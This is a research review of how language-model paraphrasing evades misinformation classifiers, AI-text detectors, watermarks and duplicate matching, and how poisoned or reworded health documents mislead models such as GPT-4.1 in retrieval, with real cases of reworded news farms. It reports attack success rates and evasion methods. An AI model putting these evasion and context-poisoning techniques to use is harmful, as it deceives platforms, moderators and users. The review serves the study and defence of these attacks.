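An attacker whose post gets blocked can reword it and try again. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2025) simulated this with up to 50 attempts per text in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*. They chose that limit because estimates of how many posts a day social media sites allow range from 10 to 100. The classifiers covered four kinds of content, and the table shows how often an LLM-based attack changed the verdict of one of them, BERT. Similarity in meaning is scored from 0 to 1.

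| Content | Average length | Verdict changed, lighter rewording | Similarity | Verdict changed, heavier rewording | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda in news sentences | 24 words | 39% | 0.71 | 56% | 0.54 |
| Claims with evidence | 41 words | 44% | 0.82 | 64% | 0.73 |
| Rumours in Twitter threads | 320 words | 14% | 0.87 | 17% | 0.69 |
| Hyperpartisan news articles | 709 words | 19% | 0.94 | 30% | 0.90 |

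Heavier rewording changed the verdict more often but kept less of the meaning. Long texts were harder to disguise within 50 attempts. Newer and larger classifiers weren't consistently harder to fool. One classifier was based on Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. Heavier rewording changed its verdict on 73% of the propaganda sentences, compared with 56% for BERT. On claims with evidence, Gemma did better than BERT, with 57% of verdicts changed compared with 64%.

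Two linguists compared successful examples from this LLM-based attack with those from the best rival method, which usually replaced single words. When they had a preference, they chose the LLM-based version as closer in meaning 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the content. In one example, the original text said that Sleipnir, the horse of Norse myth, has eight legs. The LLM-based version changed this to "eight hooves!", while the rival version gave the horse six legs. The linguists judged only which version was closer, so the one they preferred could still have changed the claim.

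Paraphrasing guided by a detector's feedback generally evades the detector more often than plain paraphrasing. Przybyła and colleagues gave their simulated attacker a numerical credibility score, whereas a real user would normally learn only whether a post was accepted or rejected, so their success rates may overstate what an attacker could achieve on a real platform. They also count a changed verdict in either direction as a success and don't hold the false-alarm rate fixed.

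### Machine-text detectors

The best-controlled early test of paraphrasing used detectors of machine-generated text. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) built a paraphraser that rewords whole paragraphs and used it on text from three language models. They set each detector's cut-off so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts, and used the same cut-off for the originals and the paraphrases. The table shows how much of the text from GPT-2, the oldest of the three models, each detector caught.

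| Detector | Original | Light paraphrase | Heavy paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 97.1% | 57.2% |
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 28.7% | 4.6% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6% | 19.2% | 14.8% |
| GPTZero | 13.9% | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| RankGen | 13.5% | 15.8% | 28.5% |

Watermarking, in which a provider adds a hidden statistical pattern to a model's word choices, survived paraphrasing best. DetectGPT checks whether a language model assigns a text a higher probability than slightly altered versions of it, as it usually does for machine-written text. Paraphrasing removes much of the difference in probability.

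RankGen caught more text after paraphrasing. Its developers trained it to recognise good continuations of a passage, not machine writing, and Krishna and colleagues think it caught more because the paraphrases fitted the preceding text less well.

The table also shows that some of these tools performed poorly even before paraphrasing. GPTZero missed about 86% of the original machine text, so paraphrasing could not lower its detection rate much further. Results also varied by task. When GPT-3.5 continued Wikipedia passages, paraphrasing cut the share that OpenAI's classifier caught from 30.0% to 15.6%, but when it wrote long answers to questions, the share fell only from 40.5% to 38.1%. OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

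Krishna and colleagues used an automatic measure to score how close each paraphrase was in meaning to its original, and counted it as faithful if it scored above a typical pair of human paraphrases. Between 88% and 99% of the paraphrases met this standard, and a separate human evaluation supported the result. The test therefore meets all three conditions. Its main limitation as evidence about paraphraser attacks is that a machine wrote all of the originals, while an attacker may well start from a falsehood that a person wrote.

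#### More recent results

In recent tests, the effect of paraphrasing on detectors ranged from almost none to substantial. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) introduced a detector called SurpMark and compared it with two others on text from three language models. After paraphrasing, SurpMark lost between 0.3 and 0.7 points out of 100. Fast-DetectGPT lost between 1.5 and 2.7, and Lastde++ between 0.7 and 5.2.

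These results come from SurpMark's own developers and cover only one paraphraser. A detector's overall score can also fall slightly while its detection rate at a strict cut-off falls further. For this reason, Krishna and colleagues recommend measuring detection at a fixed, low false-alarm rate rather than using AUROC, and Shill and Nandi's later results support this recommendation.

*ARB* (2026), which presents a benchmark for machine-text detectors, cites a larger loss. Mady and colleagues found that detectors that were almost perfect on unaltered ChatGPT answers lost about 12 to 13 points of accuracy when the answers had been translated, summarised or paraphrased. The figure covers all three changes, so paraphrasing alone may have had a smaller or larger effect. *ARB* also cites a 2025 report that many detectors struggle with text from "humanisers", tools meant to make machine writing look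 human.

How well current detectors work on paraphrased text depends on the detector, the paraphraser, the kind of text and how many false alarms the user will accept.

### Why the two kinds of detector can disagree

Suppose a person writes an angry post, full of capital letters, claiming that toothpaste cures pimples. A fake-news detector may flag it for its tone, while a machine-text detector should pass it. If a language model then rewords the post calmly, the fake-news detector may pass it and the machine-text detector may flag it. These results don't conflict, because one detector is meant to identify false claims and the other to identify machine-written text.

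None of the experiments above shows how often this happens. Das and Dodge used no machine-text detectors, and Krishna and colleagues used no human-written falsehoods. *ARB* comes closer in one respect, because it includes human-written content that a language model has polished or reworded. The correct label for such text is debatable, since a machine has put a person's ideas into words.

A platform that used both kinds of detector might cancel out the attacker's advantage. Suppose a fake-news detector catches 90% of human-written falsehoods but only 80% of their paraphrases, and a machine-text detector flags 1% of the originals and 50% of the paraphrases. If the two work independently and the platform acts when either one raises a flag, it catches

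1 − 0.10 × 0.99 ≈ 90% of the originals

1 − 0.20 × 0.50 = 90% of the paraphrases

The attacker gains nothing from rewording, but the platform gets false alarms because many people use language models to polish harmless posts. If half of all harmless posts had been polished this way and the machine-text detector flagged 50% of those, it would flag a quarter of all harmless posts. A platform could use such a flag to decide what to check first, but not as grounds for removal.

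The two kinds of detector can also agree for a bad reason. Das and Dodge cite a 2023 paper by Su and colleagues, which found that fake-news detectors were more likely to flag LLM-generated text as fake, apparently because of its typical wording. If so, rewording by machine would make false stories easier to catch, but it would also make the detectors more likely to flag true ones.

This could explain part of Das and Dodge's result. If their detectors treated machine wording as a sign that an item was fake, they would have misjudged many of the paraphrased real items, and accuracy would have fallen even if no more fakes got through. Separate results for the real and fake items would show whether this happened.

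If a machine wrote the original falsehood, paraphrasing may hide the text from a machine-text detector, as in Krishna and colleagues' experiments, while a fact-checking system that relies on the claim still catches it.

### Matching against known text

Variety matters most to an attacker when a platform keeps a copy of what it has removed and looks for matches. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how well this kind of matching copes with rewording, though they used ordinary news articles, not known falsehoods. Their program breaks each text into overlapping sequences of five words and calculates the Jaccard similarity of two texts A and B:

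J(A, B) = (sequences in both texts) / (different sequences in the two texts combined)

It links two articles if J is about 0.6 or higher. Changing one word can alter five sequences, so J falls much faster than the share of unchanged words.

The researchers made two kinds of copy from each of 200 articles. For the first, they edited the article as a newspaper might edit agency news, by removing the credit, the first line and the last 30%. The program linked 92% of these copies to their originals, with a median J of 0.81. For the second, the language model phi4 reworded the article with instructions to keep every fact, name and number. The program linked none of these copies to their originals, and the median J was 0.04. It also linked none of the versions reworded by Llama 3.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

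The comparison is fair in that it used the same cut-off for both kinds of copy. However, 27 of 150 pairs the program linked in a separate collection of real news were false matches, all caused by standard text such as login pages. The check on meaning is weaker. Metales and colleagues asked for faithful rewordings, but phi4's were about a quarter shorter than the originals, so they may have left out some content.

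Matching by content works much better. Metales and colleagues also compared the names in two articles, assuming that a rewording adds few new names while an independent report of the same event adds several. This comparison separated machine rewordings from 100 independent reports with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. The best embedding model they tried did about as well, as did a simple word comparison that gives rare words more weight.

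Comparing names may be less useful for health misinformation, because a claim such as "toothpaste cures pimples" has none of the names of people, places and organisations that a paraphraser has to keep in a long news story. Even in news, the method recognised only 17% of ordinary articles that drew on the same source as an earlier one.

#### When variants look like separate sources

Variants that escape matching may also seem to confirm each other. Metales and colleagues tested this by giving four language models 80 false claims about invented people, along with supporting news reports from invented outlets, and asking whether each claim was true. The table shows how many of the claims each model accepted.

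| Judge | One report | Three identical reports | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. They had no other information about these people, so they relied on the reports.

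Only Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly more willing to believe a false claim after three differently worded reports than after three identical copies. Llama 3.2 was more sceptical of reworded reports than of identical copies, and for phi4 the difference was too small to be significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after one report.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the best at using information about where reports came from. It accepted none of the false claims when three identical reports came with a note that they were reprints of one story, but it still accepted 36% when the reports were worded differently and came with a note that they were rewrites of one story.

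## What paraphrased documents do to AI answers

Metales and colleagues used claims about invented people, but health questions often have answers that a language model has already learned. Amirshahi and colleagues gave six language models the attack documents released by Bigdeli and colleagues as context for the same health questions. Paraphrased harmful pages usually lowered the models' accuracy compared with no document, but by less than the original harmful pages did.

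### One document at a time

In the main experiment, a model answered each question with a single document as context. The researchers supplied the documents directly, so a document did not have to rank well in a search. They tested every helpful page, every original harmful page and six sets of attack documents (few-shot generation counts as two sets, one for each kind of example). The models also answered each question without a document. Each model gave nearly 10,000 answers in total.

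The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and three open models: Phi-4, Llama 3 8B and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. All six date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may respond differently.

Each question came in three versions. The neutral version asks whether toothpaste cures pimples. In the consistent version, the user leans towards the correct answer, mentioning the claim and saying they don't believe it. In the inconsistent version, the user leans towards the wrong answer, saying their doctor recommended toothpaste and asking how it works. For a treatment that does work, the last two versions swap wording.

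Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged which side each answer took. Ground-truth alignment is the share of answers whose stance matches the medically correct one. The second model that checked its labels was GPT-4o mini, and Amirshahi and colleagues measured the agreement between the two with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of answers that got the same label from both models and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.90 for TREC 2020 and 0.82 for TREC 2021. If chance agreement were 50%, these values would mean that the two models gave the same label 95% and 91% of the time.

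This is agreement between two language models, which could share the same mistakes. The researchers did not compare the labels with human ones. The measure is also coarse. An answer that takes neither side fails to match the correct stance, as does one that recommends a useless treatment. An answer on the correct side counts as a success even if it contains bad advice.

### Paraphrases compared with their originals

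The tables show ground-truth alignment for neutral questions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Document, TREC 2021 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% (74.1–100) | 81.6% (66.7–96.3) | 63.0% (44.4–81.5) |
| Helpful | 98.2% (96.5–99.6) | 98.7% (96.9–100) | 92.6% (89.1–95.6) |
| Original harmful | 37.7% (30.9–45.1) | 43.4% (36.0–50.9) | 33.7% (26.9–40.6) |
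| Paraphrase | 62.9% (56.8–69.0) | 57.7% (51.1–64.2) | 56.8% (50.2–63.3) |
| Liar | 4.4% (1.7–7.0) | 2.6% (0.9–4.8) | 1.3% (0.0–3.1) |

| Document, TREC 2020 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% (72.7–100) | 86.3% (72.7–100) | 86.3% (72.7–100) |
| Helpful | 95.3% (92.2–97.9) | 94.8% (91.2–97.9) | 92.8% (89.1–96.4) |
| Original harmful | 70.3% (62.0–78.5) | 80.2% (72.7–86.8) | 62.0% (52.9–70.2) |
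| Paraphrase | 83.4% (78.2–88.6) | 85.5% (80.3–90.2) | 73.1% (66.8–79.3) |
| Liar | 19.2% (14.0–24.9) | 31.1% (24.9–37.8) | 23.3% (17.6–29.5) |

Paraphrases misled the models less than the originals did in all 36 comparisons (six models, two collections and three versions of the question). The gap was 13 to 32 percentage points on TREC 2021 and 5 to 17 on TREC 2020. The comparisons are not independent, because all the models read the same documents.

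The confidence intervals are probably also too narrow. Their widths are what we would expect if every answer were independent, but each question has eight or nine paraphrases on average. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.3, the interval for GPT-4.1 with paraphrases on TREC 2021 would widen from about ±6 points to about ±11. GPT-4.1's 25-point gap would still be convincing, but GPT-5's 14-point gap would be less so.

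On the COVID-19 questions of TREC 2020, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did almost as well with a paraphrase as with no document, while the three open models lost between 13 and 25 points. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models more heavily to resist misinformation about COVID-19 than about everyday remedies. Another possible reason is that some of the harmful pages from 2020 may be outdated journalism. But the difference in pages can't be the whole explanation, because liar documents, which GPT-4o wrote from scratch for both collections, also did less damage on the COVID-19 questions.

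A paraphrase could still do more damage than its original if a filter would have blocked the original. For GPT-4.1 on TREC 2021, an original that reaches the model lowers alignment by 51 points and a paraphrase by 26. If the model answers as if it had no document whenever the filter blocks one, paraphrases would have to pass the filter about twice as often as originals to do equal damage. If more than about half of the originals already passed, paraphrases would do less damage even if every one of them passed.

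For GPT-5 on the same questions, the paraphrase would have to pass 1.6 times as often. These ratios are rough because the results without documents come from only 27 answers per model.

### The wording of the question

For some models, the wording of the question mattered more than the wording of the document. The table shows how well the models' answers matched the ground truth on TREC 2021 when the context was a paraphrased document.

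| Model | Consistent | Neutral | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 73.0% | 62.9% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 60.7% | 57.7% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 55.9% | 57.7% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 77.8% | 56.8% | 45.4% |
| Phi-4 | 59.4% | 55.5% | 54.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.5% | 55.0% | 44.1% |

Amirshahi and colleagues say that every model, on every collection, did best on consistent questions and worst on inconsistent ones, but the order was reversed for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

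With a document, the DeepSeek model's alignment varied by 32 points depending on the version of the question. It varied almost as much without one, from 81.6% to 51.8%, so most of this effect comes from the user's assumption. Adding a paraphrase lowered alignment by only 4 to 6 points for each version of the question.

### Why paraphrases may have lost some of their effect

Amirshahi and colleagues explain that a liar document can state its false answer freely, whereas a paraphrase has the same limits as the harmful page it rewords and may sound less natural. This could explain why paraphrases mislead less than liar documents, but not why they mislead less than their originals, which share those limits. The researchers leave the originals out when they order the attacks by strength, which makes this gap easy to miss.

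#### Unequal numbers of documents

Part of the gap could come from the two averages weighting the questions differently. Bigdeli and colleagues made one paraphrase for each helpful page, so a question with many helpful pages and few harmful ones counts for more in the average for paraphrases than in the average for originals.

For example, suppose one question has ten helpful pages and two harmful ones, and a model answers it correctly 90% of the time whether it is given an original or a paraphrase. Another question has four helpful pages and ten harmful ones, and the model is right 30% of the time with either. The average for the originals is (2 × 90% + 10 × 30%) / 12, or 40%. The average for the paraphrases is (10 × 90% + 4 × 30%) / 14, or about 73%. The averages differ by 33 points even though paraphrasing had no effect on the model's accuracy on either question.

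The real imbalance is probably smaller than in this example, but it could skew the results in the same direction. Questions with many helpful pages and few harmful ones may be those with the best-known answers, which a model would tend to get right anyway. The results for the liar documents, which are weighted the same way as the paraphrases, somewhat limit how much this could explain. GPT-4.1 was right only 4.4% of the time with them on TREC 2021, so it would answer few questions correctly whatever it read. Averaging the results within each question and then across questions would remove the problem.

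#### Paraphrases that changed sides

Softened claims, already a possible reason for the paraphrases' poor ranking, could also explain why they misled the models less. In the extreme case, some paraphrases no longer took the harmful side at all. Suppose a share x of them had the same effect as helpful pages, and the rest had the same effect as the originals. For GPT-4.1 on TREC 2021,

37.7% + x (98.2% − 37.7%) = 62.9%

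which gives x = 42%. The same calculation gives between 26% and 39% for the other five models. Since all six read the same paraphrases, x should be the same for each, though sampling error could explain some of the spread.

If the whole gap came from paraphrases losing the harmful stance, only 58% to 74% of them would have kept it. A higher stance score would mean that something else also contributed, but the paraphraser's score appears only in a chart.

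The scores that Bigdeli and colleagues report show that stance can make a large difference. On TREC 2021, the documents GPT-4o wrote from few-shot examples took the harmful side 13.5 percentage points less often when the examples were about unrelated questions than when they were about the same question. GPT-4.1 answered correctly 20.5% of the time when given the documents based on unrelated examples, and 6.1% of the time when given the others. This 14.4-point gap is about what we would expect if GPT-4.1 simply followed each document's stance, though the two sets of documents may also differ in other ways.

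#### Weaker claims on the same side

A stance score misses softening that leaves a document on the same side. "Toothpaste cures pimples" and "Many people find that toothpaste helps with pimples" both take the harmful side, but the second gives a model less reason to change the correct answer it would otherwise give. Bigdeli and colleagues warn in *Led to Mislead* that excessive changes can dilute a document's message, but they did not test this general remark on these paraphrases.

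The rewriter's results make it less certain that paraphrasing just made the tone too mild. GPT-4o was told to make the rewriter's documents more convincing, but GPT-4.1 was right about as often with them as with paraphrases (60.7% against 62.9% on TREC 2021, and 86.0% against 83.4% on TREC 2020). GPT-4o may have softened the claims in both sets anyway, or the cause may be something else the two sets share, such as the unequal weighting or the loss of persuasive details like patient stories and named doctors.

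Softening is a plausible explanation, but neither team describes a test of it. Researchers could compare each released paraphrase with its original, note where the claim became weaker, and check whether the models' answers improved mainly in those cases. For a stronger test, they could restore the claim's original strength in the paraphrase, keep the rest of the new wording, and check whether the wrong answers returned.

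### A pool full of attack documents

The single-document test skips the search step, but another experiment by Amirshahi and colleagues includes it. They split all the documents into overlapping 512-word passages and used MonoT5, one of the rankers from the earlier search experiments, to select the ten best passages for each question. GPT-4.1 then answered with those ten as context.

Attack passages filled 92% of the places on TREC 2020 and 94% on TREC 2021. On neutral questions, GPT-4.1 was right only 24.9% of the time on TREC 2020 and 13.0% on TREC 2021. On inconsistent questions, it was right 4.3% of the time on TREC 2021.

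These results provide little evidence about the effect of paraphrasing, because the pool contained all six sets of attack documents at once. Attack documents already made up 1,158 of the 1,472 documents for TREC 2020 and 1,374 of the 1,778 for TREC 2021.

| Kind of document | TREC 2020, share of documents | TREC 2020, share of top ten | TREC 2021, share of documents | TREC 2021, share of top ten |
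|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, six sets | 79% | 92% | 77% | 94% |
| Helpful | 13% | 5% | 13% | 5% |
| Original harmful | 8% | 3% | 10% | 2% |

More than nine of every ten documents MonoT5 picked were attack documents, compared with nearly eight if it had picked at random. Both kinds of human-written page lost places, so the result does not suggest that MonoT5 favored documents because they were false.

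Even this comparison is uncertain, because MonoT5 ranked passages, the known base rate is for documents, and longer documents yield more passages. If every human-written page for TREC 2020 had four passages and every attack document had one, attack passages would have been only 48% of the pool, and their 92% share of the top ten would show a much stronger preference for them.

Only a sixth of the attack documents were paraphrases, and the 92% and 94% are not broken down by type of attack. Paraphrases mostly ranked poorly in Bigdeli and colleagues' experiments, while liar and few-shot documents ranked very well. Each question had about 26 liar and few-shot documents, more than enough to fill ten places, so GPT-4.1 may have seen few paraphrases. If an attacker had added only the paraphrases, they would have made up 38% of the documents for TREC 2020 and 36% for TREC 2021. Testing that pool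 would show much more about the paraphrase attack.

The pooled test also seems to cover fewer questions than the single-document test. Its percentages match whole numbers of answers out of 16 questions for TREC 2020 and 23 for TREC 2021, while the full sets have 22 and 27. If those are the totals, the 24.9% is four correct answers out of 16, and the 4.3% is one out of 23.

### Adding helpful evidence

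Amirshahi and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 one helpful document and one harmful or attack document, in both orders. They report numbers for only a few combinations and show the paraphrase results in a chart.

| Attack document and collection | Alone | With a helpful document first | With a helpful document second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar, TREC 2021 | 1.7% | 39.1% | 45.0% |
| Few-shot, same-question examples, TREC 2021 | 7.4% | 41.1% | 48.8% |
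| Few-shot, same-question examples, TREC 2020 | 54.9% | 68.3% | 76.7% |

The first two rows are for consistent questions. The researchers describe the third row as neutral, but its starting value (55.0%) matches their result for consistent questions, not neutral ones (39.9%).

Adding a helpful document restored much of the lost accuracy, but not all of it. On TREC 2021, GPT-4.1 was still right less than half the time with one helpful document and one liar document, compared with 92.5% of the time on consistent questions without any documents.

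In all three rows, alignment was 6 to 8 points higher when the helpful document came second, but Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that the order of the two documents hardly matters, because most of the confidence intervals overlap. Amirshahi's master's thesis, *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence* (2026), adds a second study in which five models checked scientific claims about COVID-19 and rumours in the news. In that study, document order did affect the verdicts, and the models often reversed a verdict when the evidence supported the opposite conclusion.

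In a final experiment, GPT-4.1 received ten passages, either eight helpful ones followed by two attack passages or eight attack passages followed by two helpful ones. When most were helpful, it answered every consistent question on TREC 2021 correctly, whichever attack was used. When most were attack passages, accuracy depended heavily on the attack. On consistent questions from TREC 2020, GPT-4.1 was right 87.5% of the time with paraphrases and 93.8% with passages from the rewriter, but only 25% with passages from liar documents.

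If this test also used 16 questions, the results for paraphrases and the rewriter differ by only one answer, while GPT-4.1 answered 14 questions correctly with paraphrases and four with liar documents. Amirshahi concludes that even one helpful document in an otherwise adversarial pool substantially improves the answers. But that improvement can be limited, since most answers were still wrong with liar documents even though two of the ten passages were helpful. With paraphrases, GPT-4.1 did about as well as it had with a single paraphrase and no helpful evidence (87.1%), so the helpful passages had little harm to undo.

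## Rewording in deployed search and news systems

Most of the rewording that investigators have documented outside the laboratory starts from ordinary news. Website operators use language models to reword other outlets' articles, usually to earn advertising money and sometimes to fill propaganda sites. A paraphraser attack starts from a harmful document, but these operators use the same technique against deployed search engines and news feeds.

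Journalists have found rewritten articles in Google News, and some have ranked above the originals in Google Search. Other investigators counted sites, visitors or citations. None of them measured how reworded harmful pages rank in a live search engine.

### News articles reworded for advertising money

*Plagiarism-Bot?* (Brewster, Wang and Palmer, 2023) identified 37 websites that used chatbots to reword articles from outlets such as CNN, Reuters and the New York Times without credit. The research was done for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The count is old, but most later counts include machine-written sites of any kind, not just those with clear signs of rewording.

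All 37 sites had published at least one article containing a chatbot's error message. On one site, a story about an American football player ended with a chatbot's remark that it had tried to make the article "Google-friendly". Brewster and colleagues traced the story to the New York Times and found phrases from the original in the new version. The remark suggests that the operator wanted the article to rank higher, but nobody measured whether it did.

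Searching for chatbot error messages mostly finds large, careless operations. Suppose a chatbot leaves a message in 1 of every 1,000 articles it rewords, and nobody checks the text. A site with 5,000 articles has a 99% chance of publishing at least one message, and a site with 20 has a 2% chance. This method would probably miss an attacker who posted a few reworded health pages. Brewster and colleagues think hundreds or even thousands of other sites were rewording articles undetected.

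Brewster and colleagues also ran 43 of the rewritten articles through Grammarly's plagiarism checker, which compares a text with billions of web pages. The checker failed to find the source of 34 articles and rated 10 of those 34 as free of plagiarism. This fits the laboratory finding that rewording defeats matching by word sequences. However, they don't report testing exact copies of the same articles, so some of the failures may have had causes other than rewording.

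### Reworded news on propaganda sites

CopyCop, also called Storm-1516, is a Russian influence network that runs websites posing as local news outlets. The security company Recorded Future first described it in May 2024. At that time CopyCop published over 19,000 articles a month, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) attributes more than 300 new sites to the network in roughly the first nine months of 2025.

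Many of these articles are not faithful paraphrases. Recorded Future (2024) concluded that the operators very likely took legitimate news and added partisan bias, so the new version could take a side that the original did not. By June 2024, Recorded Future found that the operators were also copying from Russian state media and from outlets accused of spreading false information. A faithful rewording of a false story from these sources would be a paraphraser attack, but the count of 19,000 articles doesn't separate true originals from false ones.

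One story from June 2025 comes close to a paraphraser attack. Silver City News, a CopyCop site, published an "exclusive" about a huge planned Russian attack on Ukraine, based on supposedly leaked NATO intelligence. The article ended with a chatbot's note describing the text as a rewrite that kept the key details. Two other pro-Russian networks then spread the story. Recorded Future shows no earlier version of the text, so readers can't tell what the rewording changed or whether it helped the story spread.

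Recorded Future relied on shared infrastructure as well as leftover chatbot text. For example, 35 sites aimed at American readers had the same registration date and almost certainly the same server. Rewording an article doesn't hide this kind of link. The operators probably run open language models on their own servers, so companies that sell access to chatbots would not see this activity on their own systems.

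The reworded news seems to have reached few people through social media. When Recorded Future published its report, only six of the 35 American sites had carried CopyCop's own planted stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 just republished news from elsewhere. In June 2024, Recorded Future had found "little to no amplification" of the network's new AI-generated content.

By contrast, the planted stories often get high engagement, with help from pro-Russian influencers. Recorded Future believes the ordinary articles are there to make the sites look credible. They could do that even if hardly anyone shared them. Social media mentions also don't measure search ranking, so readers may have found some of the reworded articles through search.

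### Counts of machine-written news sites

*Rise of the Newsbots* (Sadeghi and Arvanitis, 2023) identified 49 news sites that seemed to be almost entirely machine-written. NewsGuard (2026) had counted 3,006 such "AI content farms" by March 2026 and 3,749 by June, according to La Región's *La mentira ya trabaja a tres turnos* (2026) for the June figure. NewsGuard now uses a machine-text detector to find candidates, and its analysts remove the false positives. Part of the increase may therefore come from better detection, and the count could still miss sites whose text escapes the detector.

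NewsGuard's *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, lists a site if much of its content is machine-written, it has little human oversight, it looks like the work of human journalists, and it doesn't disclose its use of AI. None of these criteria concerns whether the content is reworded or whether it is true. NewsGuard has linked 358 of the 3,006 listed sites, or 12%, to Storm-1516.

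Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the French publication Next, has compiled a much longer list. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports that he had found about 15,000 sites in French alone. Manach checks whether a site's authors exist, how much they publish and who owns the site. He avoids automatic detectors because they make too many mistakes.

In May 2024, when Manach had found about 75 sites, he and his students discovered that at least a quarter of them consisted of plagiarised articles. Some of the copied articles were translations and others were paraphrases, so the share of sites that reworded articles in the same language may have been lower. The figure also comes from an early sample and may not hold for the 15,000 sites he has found since.

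| Count | Main evidence | Do the sites reword articles? |
|---|---|---|
| 37 sites, Brewster and colleagues | Chatbot error messages and comparison with originals | Yes |
| 35 American CopyCop sites, Recorded Future | Leftover chatbot text and a shared server | Almost certainly |
| 3,749 sites, NewsGuard | A machine-text detector and human review | An unknown share do |
| 15,000 French-language sites, Manach | Authors, ownership and style | An unknown share do |

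According to Manach, operators paraphrase articles to avoid accusations of "duplicate content". He has also seen 500 articles a day appear under one byline, including several versions of the same stories. The aim was to raise the chance that at least one would appear in Google Discover, a feed that suggests articles without a search query, or on Microsoft's MSN portal. Manach's account doesn't show how much either practice helps operators.

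### How many people visit these sites

From 8,900 sites that were at least partly machine-written, Krug and Manach (2025), in *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA*, selected the 251 that had appeared among the 1,000 sites Discover recommended most. In October 2025, 15.7 million people in France, about a quarter of the population, visited at least one of the selected sites. The audience-measurement company Médiamétrie had data on 231 of them, from a panel of 20,000 people.

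By April 2026 the audience had reached 23 million, or almost 40% of the population, according to GESTE, Médiamétrie and Next's *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026). That edition also included sites that MSN recommended, so its figure isn't exactly comparable with the earlier one.

Google was the main route to these sites. In the October data, 77% of visits came just after a visit to a Google site, though the researchers did not track clicks. In April, Google accounted for over 60% of traffic and Meta for 17%. Google's high share is expected because the researchers chose sites that Google Discover had recommended.

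The 251 sites were less than 3% of the 8,900 on the list. Most of the others had never been among Discover's top 1,000, although some of their owners may not have tried to get them there, since many of these sites exist mainly to link to other sites. The audience was also concentrated on a few sites. Of the 186 sites that panel members visited, 87% had fewer than 250,000 visitors a month, while six had more than 2 million. Visitors spent an average of 25 seconds per page, compared with 68 seconds on news sites in general.

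Visitor numbers show that machine-written sites can reach a large audience, but we can't tell from them whether the machine wording helped. Manach says that almost 20% of the 1,000 sites Discover recommended most in the summer of 2025 were AI-generated. To know whether Discover favours such sites, we would need their share of all the sites it could have recommended.

That share could easily be above 20%. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI?* reports signs of AI authorship in about 34% of sampled pages published after ChatGPT's release. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports a count by the marketing firm Graphite in which machines and people produced roughly equal numbers of new articles. Neither figure is specific to French news sites, so the baseline is still missing, and the French figures don't confirm or contradict the advantage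 that machine-written news had in Hu and colleagues' simulated feed.

### Google's rules on mass rewording

Google treats mass rewording as spam if the main purpose is to manipulate search rankings. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced a rule against "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages to rank higher in search rather than to help users. The rule applies whether people, machines or both produce the pages.

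Examples of violations in Google's current policy include using generative AI to make many pages that add no value for users, and copying other sites' content in bulk and disguising it with synonyms, translation or other methods. A separate rule on scraping covers copies with only slight changes. Sites that break these rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Gizmodo reported that Google's spam policies now also cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers.

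Google's rules on scaled content and scraping depend on purpose, scale and added value, not on truth. They clearly prohibit rewording thousands of accurate news stories to attract clicks, but they might not cover heavily rewording one false health page, because one page isn't "many" and the changes aren't slight. The two rules are therefore a poor fit for a small paraphraser attack, though Google's other content policies might apply.

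Neither the 2024 announcement nor the current policy gives the number of pages or sites that Google has demoted or removed for scaled content abuse. Machine-written sites were still common in Discover more than a year after the rule appeared, which suggests gaps in enforcement. But some of those sites may not have broken the rule, and the French data don't include sites that Google had already blocked.

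### Rewritten articles next to their originals

404 Media's *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles* describes several AI-generated copies of other outlets' articles in Google News. One reader sent 404 Media a screenshot of a story from CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, and what looked like another site's rewrite of it. Google replied that it focuses on the quality of content, not how people produce it.

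The magazine WIRED found that copies of its articles on spam sites ranked above the originals in Google's search results, according to Inc. Arabia. The copies included whole quotes from the originals, and some had AI-generated artwork.

These cases come closest to a live ranking test, because the original and the copy compete for the same readers. But the journalists reported copies they had noticed in the results, and they don't say how many others ranked lower or never appeared. Even if copies outranked their originals in only 50 cases out of 1,000, a journalist could find many striking examples. The original articles were also ordinary journalism, not harmful documents.

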